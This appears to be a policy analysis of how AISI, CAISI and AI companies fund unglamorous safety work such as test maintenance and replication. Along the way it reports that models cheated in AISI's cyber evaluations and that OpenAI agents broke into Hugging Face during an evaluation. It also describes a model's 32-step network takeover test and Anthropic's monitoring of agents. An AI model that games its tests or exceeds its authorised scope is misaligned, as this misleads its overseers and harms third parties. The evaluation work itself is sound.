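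AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Staff gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the test is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

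AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but it couldn't say whether well-defended systems were at risk. The test network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

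The Star reports that security experts widely cited the findings. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* repeated the main figures and cautioned that three successes in ten gave an incomplete picture. AISI used the result to urge organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs. The citations show that specialists noticed the report, but not how many organisations acted on it.

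### An unglamorous product: Inspect and its shared tests

A researcher using Inspect chooses a set of tasks, a model, the tools the model may use and a scoring rule. Inspect gives the model the tasks and can run the model's commands in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep them away from other computers. It then scores the results and keeps a detailed log. Another researcher can repeat the test on a different model.

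AISI released Inspect publicly in spring 2024. More than 50 people had contributed to it by that November, according to AISI, and more than 240 by June 2026. AISI's *Inspect AI* recorded 6,128 changes in its public history by June 2026, roughly 240 a month since the release. The project is busy, but the total doesn't separate repairs from new features, and a change may be one corrected word or a week's work.

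JJ Allaire created Inspect and led its development at AISI. He has since founded Meridian Labs, which builds extensions for Inspect. According to AISI, the independent evaluator Apollo Research gave up its own testing software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Apollo's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes getting good answers to complex questions from the development team within minutes or hours. METR, another evaluator, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. AISI's list of Inspect extensions also includes Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing how models behave.

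Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, has a separate team. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, maintained the tests under contract to AISI, according to a forum comment by Jay, head of technology and standards at Inspect Evals. The collection grew from more than 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 200 a year later.

The maintainers describe their work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). Volunteers rewrite a published benchmark for Inspect in five weeks, then run it on a leading model and compare the score with the original. If the scores differ by more than five percentage points, someone has to find out why. Such gaps are fairly common because researchers don't always publish the exact settings they used. The work is a modest form of replication. When a full run costs too much, contributors test a random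 sample, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the data.

Abbas and colleagues also recommend statistical methods that can change what a test shows. Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right and model B gets 62, and there are ten questions that only A gets right and two that only B does. The ordinary method treats the two scores as independent:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(0.0458² + 0.0485²) ≈ 0.067

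The 95% interval for A's lead is 8 ± 1.96 × 6.7 points, or −5 to 21, so the models might be equally good. The paired method uses the same invented data but calculates the difference between the models on each question, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by √100. The standard error falls to 3.4 points because questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise. The interval narrows to 1 to 15 points, so A is probably better.

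AISI's support for this work fell behind demand in autumn 2025. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal to donors, says the maintainers asked AISI to raise their capacity from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0. They got 1.2 because of budget constraints and a new requirement to include value-added tax. AISI's contract for September to November was worth £53,000. Annualised, that is about 0.3% of the institute's £66 million budget.

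The maintainers calculated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on time, but they expected to have fewer than 45. Eight staff members at AISI and CAISI had sent them detailed feedback. Among other problems, users reported tests that crashed, tests that failed without anyone noticing, and doubts about quality that made them repeat the same checks themselves. An update to one outside software library had stopped some tests from working entirely. Arcadia Impact was asking for money, so it had reason to emphasize the shortage, but its description of the faults is specific.

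Private donors gave Arcadia Impact the $50,000 it wanted. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or millions. By November 2026 another London nonprofit, Generality Labs, was maintaining the tests. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) accepts code only from approved contributors and asks everyone else to report faults and send logs. The job consists of dozens of small problems. For example, *Inspect Evals* warns that one test doesn't run on recent versions of the Python programming language because it relies on a library that the project installs only on older ones.

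In July 2025 AISI signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK for research and tests on hacking and autonomous AI, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). That is about thirty times what AISI had paid or promised Arcadia Impact for Inspect Evals that year. The comparison is rough because the contract notice gives no duration and the work may include some software.

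### How far the Mythos result depended on the software

AISI's report on Mythos Preview doesn't mention Inspect, but the staff probably used it. AISI says it uses Inspect for many of its tests of frontier models, and it maintains a package, Inspect Cyber, for building hacking tests.

If so, a software fault could have changed the headline result. A broken tool can make a capable model look weak, because the model's correct commands have no effect. A scoring error can make a weak model look capable. When a result rests on ten attempts, one wrongly scored attempt moves the success rate by ten percentage points.

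Evaluators also have to read the logs to check whether models cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file gets the same automatic score as one that breaks into the system, so a team that didn't read the logs could publish cheating as success. AISI has built log-reading software for Inspect to help with this, and that software also has to be maintained.

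The Mythos result depended less on Inspect Evals, because AISI designed The Last Ones itself and could have run it even if every shared test had been broken. AISI would have got the same result without the shared tests, but would have had less reason to trust it. According to Arcadia Impact, staff run these tests before a testing exercise to confirm that the equipment works with a new model, and during the exercise to check whether a strange result is plausible.

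Evaluators need working software, but it doesn't have to be Inspect, since Apollo and others had their own before. Replacing the software takes months, and AISI published its report six days after Anthropic's announcement. Of the two versions of the invented 100-person body, this case is much closer to the one in which reports lose their value if nobody maintains the tools.

### The Alignment Project

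The Alignment Project is AISI's largest grant programme. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new donors had raised that to £27 million by February 2026. The money went to about 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging around £450,000.

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied for AISI's alignment research funding, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one applicant in 13. The funded teams include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training more predictable.

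The fund's public donors include the research funder UKRI, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian governments' safety institutes. Its corporate donors are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its charitable donors include Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits when the fund began.

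Applicants first submitted a short proposal, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the quality of the team. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their plans with a "research sponsor". A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full applications.

Outside funders can influence which proposals receive grants. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. AISI's *How to apply* says that funders other than AISI may set their own terms for grants. The rules don't specify how much a funder's score counts, and AISI hasn't published the scores. A company that contributes funding could therefore favour proposals that suit its own research and leave the rest to public money, though there is no evidence that any company has done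 so.

The process limits this influence because the first-stage criteria are public, the panel must use criteria set in advance, and no single company provided most of the money. Companies also have good reasons to want alignment research to succeed. The greater risk is that they would pass over a project likely to show that a popular commercial method doesn't work. An outsider couldn't detect that without seeing the rejected applications.

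Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board, also has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, one of the winners. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board did the assessment, but doesn't name them. Bengio may have had no part in it, and publishing the names would show whether he did.

The fund's criteria favour new ideas over upkeep. Applicants had to explain what was novel about their work, and AISI wanted proposals that would "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". That rule is sensible for a fund looking for new solutions, but it would have put a team offering to repeat ten important alignment experiments at a disadvantage. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, which leaves less room for early failure than the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its scientists.

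In February 2026, AISI and ministers promised a second round of grants for that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. The 60 projects already funded keep their grants, but researchers who had planned to apply in the summer could not.

### Two smaller funds and the ministers' case for them

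AISI ran two smaller grant programmes before the Alignment Project. The systemic safety grants paid for research on how society can withstand risks from AI. The Challenge Fund covers AI security more broadly, including misuse, critical infrastructure and human oversight.

| | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
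| Total money | At most £4m, if all awards were the maximum | £5m | Over £27m |
| Largest grant | £200,000 | £200,000 | £1m |
| Applications | Unknown | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | Unknown | About 60 |
| Company donors | None known | None known | Four |

The Challenge Fund originally paid researchers only after they finished. Small organisations struggled to cover their costs in the meantime, so after three months AISI switched to monthly payments. The change cost little and helped applicants without a university's reserves.

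Ministers justified the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project mainly on economic grounds. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* reports that the AI minister, Feryal Clark, said at the fund's launch that people had to trust AI before it could boost growth and public services. Peter Kyle made a similar case for the Alignment Project in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but also mentioned national security. His successors announced the first grants at the end of an international AI summit in India, where Kanishka Narayan again called trust one of the biggest barriers to using AI.

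Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, gave a different reason at the launch. He called alignment urgent and under-resourced, and said that progress was too slow compared with AI development. His argument would hold even if nobody in Britain adopted another AI product. The ministers' argument is weaker support for slow research, because a public campaign might raise trust faster than a proof that takes five years. But raising public trust isn't one of the selection criteria, so the ministers' argument may have helped secure the funding without determining who received it.

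### Does visible work crowd out the rest?

AISI has published nearly as many posts on tools and methods as on evaluations, even in a record that favours visible work. This doesn't support a strong version of the prediction, in which AISI does little except test famous models. AISI has also helped check other people's measurements by taking part in a review of 445 benchmarks, which, according to AISI, found that popular ones often don't reliably measure what they are supposed to. CAISI has published more on methods than on models.

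AISI and CAISI appear to build and publish new tools readily but give less secure support to their upkeep. The maintainers of Inspect Evals received hundreds of pounds of public money for every £100,000 that AISI spent, while users at AISI and CAISI were running into faults in the tool. Arcadia Impact blames part of the problem on researchers' weak incentives to test their own code thoroughly, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

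AISI may have had good reasons for spending so little. Many organisations use the shared tests, so it was fair to expect others to contribute, and AISI's most important tests are private ones that its own staff maintain. Old public benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. But the staff who used Inspect Evals described it as valuable, and donors had to cover a $50,000 gap in a year when AISI had £66 million, so cost alone is not a convincing explanation.

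The theories also predicted that software with many users would do better than checks nobody had asked for, and Inspect's history is consistent with this. After its users complained and donors stepped in, its collection of tests more than doubled in the following year. Replications of AISI's own past evaluations have no such users, and AISI has not announced a replication in any of its 74 posts.

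The grants fit the theory less well. Ministers chose to announce the winners at a summit, but the Alignment Project put £27 million into research that may earn little credit for years. AISI also dropped a second round that would have given ministers another announcement. A body that cared only about publicity would probably have kept it.

None of this shows crowding out in the strict sense, where staff leave upkeep or replication to produce a report. The contract for Inspect Evals shrank in September 2025, seven months before AISI published its reports on Mythos Preview, and the maintainers cited budgets and tax rather than a busy period of model releases. The dates of repairs to Inspect are public, so a researcher could check whether repairs slowed in April 2026, when the reports came out.

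## How does this compare with the way private AI companies allocate safety work?

AI companies do some unglamorous safety work on a scale no public body can match, because their products depend on it. They have less reason to do work that mainly helps their rivals or might delay a release. Nobody appears to have published a like-for-like comparison of how companies and public AI safety bodies divide their staff, money or papers. The best substitutes are counts of company papers and a few figures companies have released about themselves.

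### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety or reliability. The model then sorted these by title and abstract into eight categories: testing, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, AI agents, interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its answers), policy, and privacy and security.

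The study shows how companies differ from academics, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies differ from AISI. Unlike AISI, university researchers answer to journals and grant committees rather than ministers, and they can rarely test a model before its release.

Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and by the end of the period only the universities paid much attention to bias. British ministers told AISI in 2025 not to focus on bias, so for now research on bias depends mostly on academics.

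Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to the risks of AI products in use. The first three columns below show their counts, in which they split the credit for a joint paper between its authors' institutions.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
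| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

These subjects account for only 4% of the companies' papers, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to commercial incentives. A company has detailed records of how people use its models and what goes wrong, but publishing findings from them could help someone sue the company or put customers off. The people best placed to study harm after release therefore have a reason not to study it.

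Some of the table supports this explanation. False statements annoy paying customers, and the five companies wrote almost as many papers on false statements as the six universities did. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and the companies published far less than their share of the papers on it. Audits and disclosure fit the explanation badly, because a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to publish slightly more than its share on them. However, seven papers are too few to prove much.

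A bigger difficulty is that universities, which have no product to protect, devoted only 6% of their papers to these subjects. Lack of data could explain much of that, because the companies keep the records. But Strauss and colleagues name concern about existential risk as a second cause inside the companies. Researchers who worry that a future model will escape human control will study the model itself, and would probably do so even if their employer made no profit.

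Paper counts also miss a lot of routine work. In the whole collection, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful requests and answers. Companies run such systems every day but seldom write papers about them. The study also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's risks and test results. A company's publications are therefore a poor guide to its maintenance work, just as AISI's blog is a poor guide to repairs of Inspect.

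An older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covers fewer companies in more detail. It found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, 10 were about making models behave well on unusual inputs, and 9 were about testing for dangerous abilities. These four areas made up 86% of the total. None of the papers were about control, meaning the oversight of AI systems that may not act as intended.

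The first version of the study left out some papers because of a fault in the researchers' code, which they corrected. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the list still missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. If he was right, the companies were even more interested in interpretability than the count suggests.

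There seems to be no newer count of this kind, and a new one might be harder to interpret. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that the institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work from competitors. If a company publishes fewer safety papers, its staff may have done less safety research, or their managers may have let them publish less of it.

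### One company's computing power

Spending would be better evidence than papers, but companies disclose little about it. Anthropic released a partial figure in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Safety's share was about 12% in the part of that research driven by AI systems.

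Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company called these estimates conservative and warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people. The estimates also cover one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

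Anthropic's spending on computing for safety can be roughly estimated. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. If safety took 6% of that $5.93 billion throughout the half-year, it cost about $356 million. AISI's whole planned budget for six months is about $40 million, or a ninth as much. Even if the true figure for Anthropic were half the estimate, the company would have spent over four times as much on computing for safety as AISI budgeted for everything.

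In the draft prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic didn't disclose what it spends on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company also told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

Any such figure is uncertain because it's unclear what counts as "safety". Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders can detect how much computing a company does more easily than they can tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Some projects do both. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful, so a company could honestly count it as either.

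In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies track several measures together, because each has different faults. They propose headcount, the distribution of computing power and how researchers spend their time, with governments collecting the most sensitive figures in confidence. They also worry that AI systems will speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because progress in safety is harder to measure. This is the multitask problem applied to automated researchers instead of employees. Anthropic's 12% is mild evidence against the worry, since safety got a larger share of AI-driven research than of research overall. But the figure measures what the company put in, not how much the automated research achieved.

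### What a company has reason to fund

Delaney and colleagues consider three commercial reasons for safety research, which can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback serves at least two of these purposes, because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult someone in public. That would explain why it was the most common subject in their count. Interpretability has a weaker link to sales, but many governments have considered rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable.

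*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes frequent, small accidents from rare catastrophes. When a chatbot invents a company's refund policy, the customer notices, and whichever developer solves the problem will win business, so competition encourages that kind of safety work. Precautions against a disaster that may never happen win few customers in the short term, and a young company that falls behind its rivals may not survive long enough to benefit from them.

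Extra safety work also has to take computing power from something else. In Gan's model, the company can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from research on more capable models, which then arrive later. Gan calculates that for a company with finances like those of one leading laboratory in 2026, slowing the research would harm customers less. But the calculation leaves out that the company would also fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Managers may therefore resist slowing the research, even if that would be better for everyone else.

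Private AI companies have another reason to hold back on safety research, because their rivals can benefit from it without paying. Trout argues that these benefits, which economists call spillovers, are large because an idea is easy to copy and the first team bears most of the cost.

A hypothetical safety project costs $10 million. It would save the company that does it $6 million, and four rivals could use the published result to save $3 million each. The project is worth doing because it would save the industry $18 million, but the company that paid for it would lose $4 million. It would lose more if the result also helped its rivals catch up. A public funder could cover the $4 million loss with a grant. If the company's own saving were $12 million, it would do the project anyway, and the grant would be unnecessary.

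Trout expects the shortage of safety research to be in exploratory work, such as attempts to build systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. He accepts that companies have extensively refined established techniques such as human feedback. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but this measures opinion, and people tend to think their field needs more research. Trout works for a company that insures AI and proposes compulsory insurance as part of the remedy, but his case for a shortage doesn't depend on that proposal.

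Companies give away some research despite the spillovers. Anthropic, for example, released its testing tool Petri for anyone to use. Publishing attracts good scientists and shows customers that a company takes risk seriously. Spillovers make such work less profitable, but it still has value to the company.

Delaney and colleagues used these incentives to predict which areas would stay neglected without outside money. They named safety by design, interactions between several AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds safety by design, so in that case a public body is paying for work that companies had little reason to do.

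Control had no papers in 2024, but Delaney and colleagues left it off their list of areas likely to stay neglected. Two years later, Anthropic was checking every action of the AI agents on its main internal platform. A public funder who had assumed from the lack of papers that companies would keep neglecting control would have been wrong.

### Do companies do the unglamorous work better?

A company owns its models and suffers directly when something goes wrong with them. Thieves who copy a model's trained parameters take something that was very expensive to produce, and customers leave within days if the service fails. Security, reliability and monitoring are therefore much closer to a company's main business than replication is to a minister's, so managers will pay for them without outside recognition.

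Anthropic's monitoring is an example of how large this work can get. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked their actions before they could carry them out, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the system must have blocked over 21,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 records a week for more automated checks. About 50 of those records reached a person each week. AISI has no comparable system to run, and without a company's help it would struggle to learn how one fails.

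These numbers don't measure how often the monitors missed something. A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is weak. To find out, someone has to plant bad behaviour and see whether the system catches it. This is slow work, and its most useful result is an embarrassing miss rate. The company has some reason to run these tests, because an undetected fault could be expensive, but it has less reason to publish the results.

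Also in August 2026, Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That was more people than the entire technical staff of AISI, the British institute, which numbered just over 100 that summer. No minister could expand a public body's staff that quickly, because the body has to obtain a budget and recruit.

The same announcement suggests that Anthropic had put too few people on these tasks before. It came a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. That incident may not have prompted the move, but it had just shown companies how much weak security could harm them. Reliability also earns money directly, because a company can keep charging for a service that keeps running, so some of the 150 engineers may have been doing ordinary product work under another name. The number comes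 from Anthropic itself, and the effect of the move will depend more on how long the engineers stay than on how many moved.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge on safety research shows how easily such work can lose out. The company promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, on aligning AI systems more intelligent than people, and set up a "superalignment" team to do it. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which Trout cites as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

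OpenAI said other teams would continue the work, and it doesn't appear to have published figures showing how much computing power alignment received. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. If the company's total then doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI got credit for the announcement immediately, but few outsiders could check whether it kept the pledge. A minister has similar incentives to announce a fund and then fail to maintain what it produced.

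Accepting a delay is more convincing evidence of a company's commitment to safety than a promise, because the company has to give something up. Anthropic disclosed in its public prospectus of October 2026 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that it won't slow development alone. But a prospectus is written for investors, who may not want to read that the company will spend their money on caution.

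On this evidence, companies are better than public bodies at unglamorous work on their own systems, at least once neglect has started to cause problems. The evidence doesn't cover work that others rely on. Anthropic protects itself by improving its own monitor, but repairing the shared tests in Inspect Evals helps every laboratory that uses them. Inspect Evals ran short of engineers in 2025, when several AI companies could easily have paid for the extra hours it needed.

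### What can a public body add?

If companies already spend far more on safety, a government could reasonably fund the work they wouldn't do. A grant for research that a company was about to do anyway saves the company money and leaves the public no safer. By this argument, AISI should avoid improving chatbots' answers and look for projects like the $10 million example, which are worth doing but unprofitable for the company that does them.

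It is hard to predict what safety work companies would do, because their incentives change with each incident and each new law, as they did for control. A fixed policy of filling gaps could also create new ones, because a company that expects the government to pay for whatever it neglects has a reason to neglect more. And the most neglected work may be work that only a company can do well, such as studying its users' conversations for signs of harm, since government-funded researchers would learn little without the data.

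The argument also seems to count against AISI's best-known activity, testing models for dangerous abilities, because this partly repeats tests that companies run on their own models before release. The repetition can be defended on the grounds that people have good reason to distrust a company's report on its own product, even if the report is entirely honest.

A recent outside review supports this. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 that drew partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the section on research and development, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed, among other things. METR is a nonprofit, so the example shows the value of an independent check without showing that the government has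 to do the checking. But METR could see the unpublished material only because Anthropic shared it.

How much a second test adds depends on why the first one might be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 new models have a dangerous flaw and the company's tests miss one flaw in five. In the first row of the table, the company fixes every flaw it finds. In the second row, its managers are in a hurry and dismiss half of them. The public body's test also misses one flaw in five, for unrelated reasons, and someone acts on every flaw it finds.

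| | Company tests alone | Public body repeats the company's test | Public body uses its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fixes every flaw it finds | 2 flawed models released | 2 | 0.4 |
| Company dismisses half the flaws it finds | 6 | 2 | 1.2 |

Repeating the company's own test is useless if the company is honest, because the test will miss the same two flaws again. If managers have ignored bad results, repeating it cuts the number of flawed releases from six to two. A different test helps in both cases but costs more to build and needs maintenance. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that a public finding stops a release. AISI has no power to stop one, so in practice the results in the second and third columns would be worse.

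Public bodies have two further advantages that a company can't easily buy. They can compare unreleased models from several competitors without a company's obvious interest in the ranking, and they can use state secrets about weapons. Both advantages are strongest in evaluation, which also brings ministers the most credit. AISI therefore does some visible work that only a public body can do well.

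The next table compares the incentives on each side. The entries are inferences from the evidence above and from what AISI and CAISI publish.

| Task | Company's incentive | Public body's incentive | Risk that nobody does enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing chatbots' false statements | Strong, because customers notice | Weak | Low |
| Monitoring a company's own agents | Strong after an incident | Weak, and it needs access | Low for the monitoring, high for outside checks on it |
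| Testing a new model before release | Moderate | Strong | Low |
| Comparing rival models | Weak, and few would trust the result | Strong | Low |
| Exploratory alignment research | Weak where rivals would benefit | Moderate, through grants | Moderate |
| Studying harm to users after release | Weak, because of lawsuits | Moderate, but companies hold the data | High |
| Maintaining shared test software | Weak, because others can pay | Weak | High |
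| Repeating old evaluations | Weak | Weak | High |

Companies and public bodies neglect the last two tasks for different reasons. A company gains too little from a repair that its rivals can also use, and a public body gets too little credit for making one. Neither can safely assume that the other is doing the work. A government that wanted to fund work that companies won't do could start with these tasks for much less than the cost of a new laboratory, since Inspect Evals needed only a few engineers.

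## Which designs protect unglamorous work, and what do they cost?

Governments can protect unglamorous work by making the whole research body more secure or by paying for the neglected tasks directly. Direct payment is more reliable, because a secure body may still spend its money on new reports. The main proposals in Congress for CAISI would mostly make the centre larger or harder to abolish, and none appears to reserve money for upkeep or replication.

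### A legal basis

If a body exists only because a minister decided to create it, the next minister can close it, and its staff have reason to prefer work that produces results quickly. Establishing the body in law makes it harder to close. In January 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wants to write CAISI into law, called it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency and said he wanted one with a "long-term mission", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

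Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding it. The law stayed in force but didn't guarantee a budget, and the office closed because it couldn't pay staff. ARIA is legally protected from abolition for ten years, but its Act doesn't guarantee it any particular sum either.

A law also reduces flexibility, since Congress has to amend it when the work changes. The bill to codify CAISI would expire after five years to limit this problem, but that brings the insecurity back. A researcher in the fourth year couldn't be sure the centre would exist long enough for them to finish a large replication project.

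### A multi-year budget

A budget that covers several years removes the penalty that yearly decisions place on slow projects. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is a partial precedent. Since the 2011 fiscal year, Congress has approved most of the department's medical budget a year ahead, and its hospitals kept running when much of the government shut down in 2013. The drawback is that officials must predict costs much earlier, and the department has sometimes had to ask for more money.

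CAISI has no such arrangement. The president signed the act that funds it for fiscal year 2026 on 23 January 2026, almost four months after the fiscal year began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). A timeline by Gates and Szakal also includes an executive-branch review of NIST's spending plan. A director who learns the budget this late will find it easier to commission a short report than to hire a permanent engineer.

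A four-year budget would solve that problem, but it may not change how effort is divided between visible and unglamorous work. AISI's support for Inspect Evals fell in 2025 even though AISI had money planned to 2030.

### A ring-fence for upkeep and replication

When money for upkeep is ring-fenced, a director gains nothing by neglecting upkeep, because the money can't be spent on reports instead. The effect depends on what the government includes in the ring-fence. In 2010 the British government ring-fenced its yearly spending on research while cutting most departments' budgets, but it left out buildings and equipment and cut their funding steeply. Ministers later restored much of that funding, often by announcing new facilities.

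A narrower ring-fence can protect replication. In 2016 the Dutch research council, NWO, set aside €3 million over three years to repeat important earlier studies. Applicants didn't have to compete with proposals for new discoveries, whereas in the Alignment Project they would have.

American budget instructions already include a minimum for measurement work. Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's explanatory statement for 2026, which gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement science but gave CAISI "up to" $10 million. The act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), tells agencies to treat this statement as guidance on allocating funds. But the $55 million minimum covers such a broad subject that NIST could spend all of it on new research and none on checking old tests.

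In the invented body of 100 staff, the funder credited unglamorous work at a quarter of its worth, so the director put about 94 people on visible work and 6 on unglamorous work. Suppose the government now imposes a tighter rule that requires at least 20 people on unglamorous work. The director will choose exactly 20, because any additional person would earn more credit by writing reports. Public value rises from 121.3 to 10√80 + 10√20, or 134.2. If the two kinds of work depend on each other, it rises from 47 to 2√(80 × 20), or 80.

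The rule could also be a mistake, since the funder may be right that most unglamorous work achieves little. The last column shows the public value if a quarter is the correct valuation and the two kinds of work are separate.

| Minimum staff on unglamorous work | Value if separate | Value if dependent | Value if the funder was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum (the director chooses 6) | 121.3 | 47 | 103.1 |
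| 20 | 134.2 | 80 | 100.6 |
| 36 | 140.0 | 96 | 95.0 |
| 50 | 141.4 | 100 | 88.4 |

When the work is separate, a minimum of 20 gains 12.9 if the funder was wrong and loses 2.5 if the funder was right, so it helps on average if the chance that the funder was wrong is above about one in six. A minimum of 50 could gain 20.2 or lose 14.7, so it helps on average only if that chance is above 42%. A government that doesn't know the right split should start with a modest minimum.

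These gains disappear if the director only changes job titles. Suppose 14 people join a "maintenance team" on paper but keep preparing reports. The official split is 80 to 20, but the real split is still 94 to 6, so public value stays at 121.3, or 47 in the dependent version. If seven of the 14 actually move to maintenance, the value reaches 129.3, or 67.

Relabelling can be honest. An engineer who adapts Inspect to a new OpenAI model is both maintaining a tool and preparing next week's report. A researcher who runs last year's test on this year's model can call it a replication, even if readers will be more interested in the new score. Timesheets won't separate these cases, so the government would learn more by measuring how long users wait for a repair, or by asking an outsider to choose which old tests the staff must repeat.

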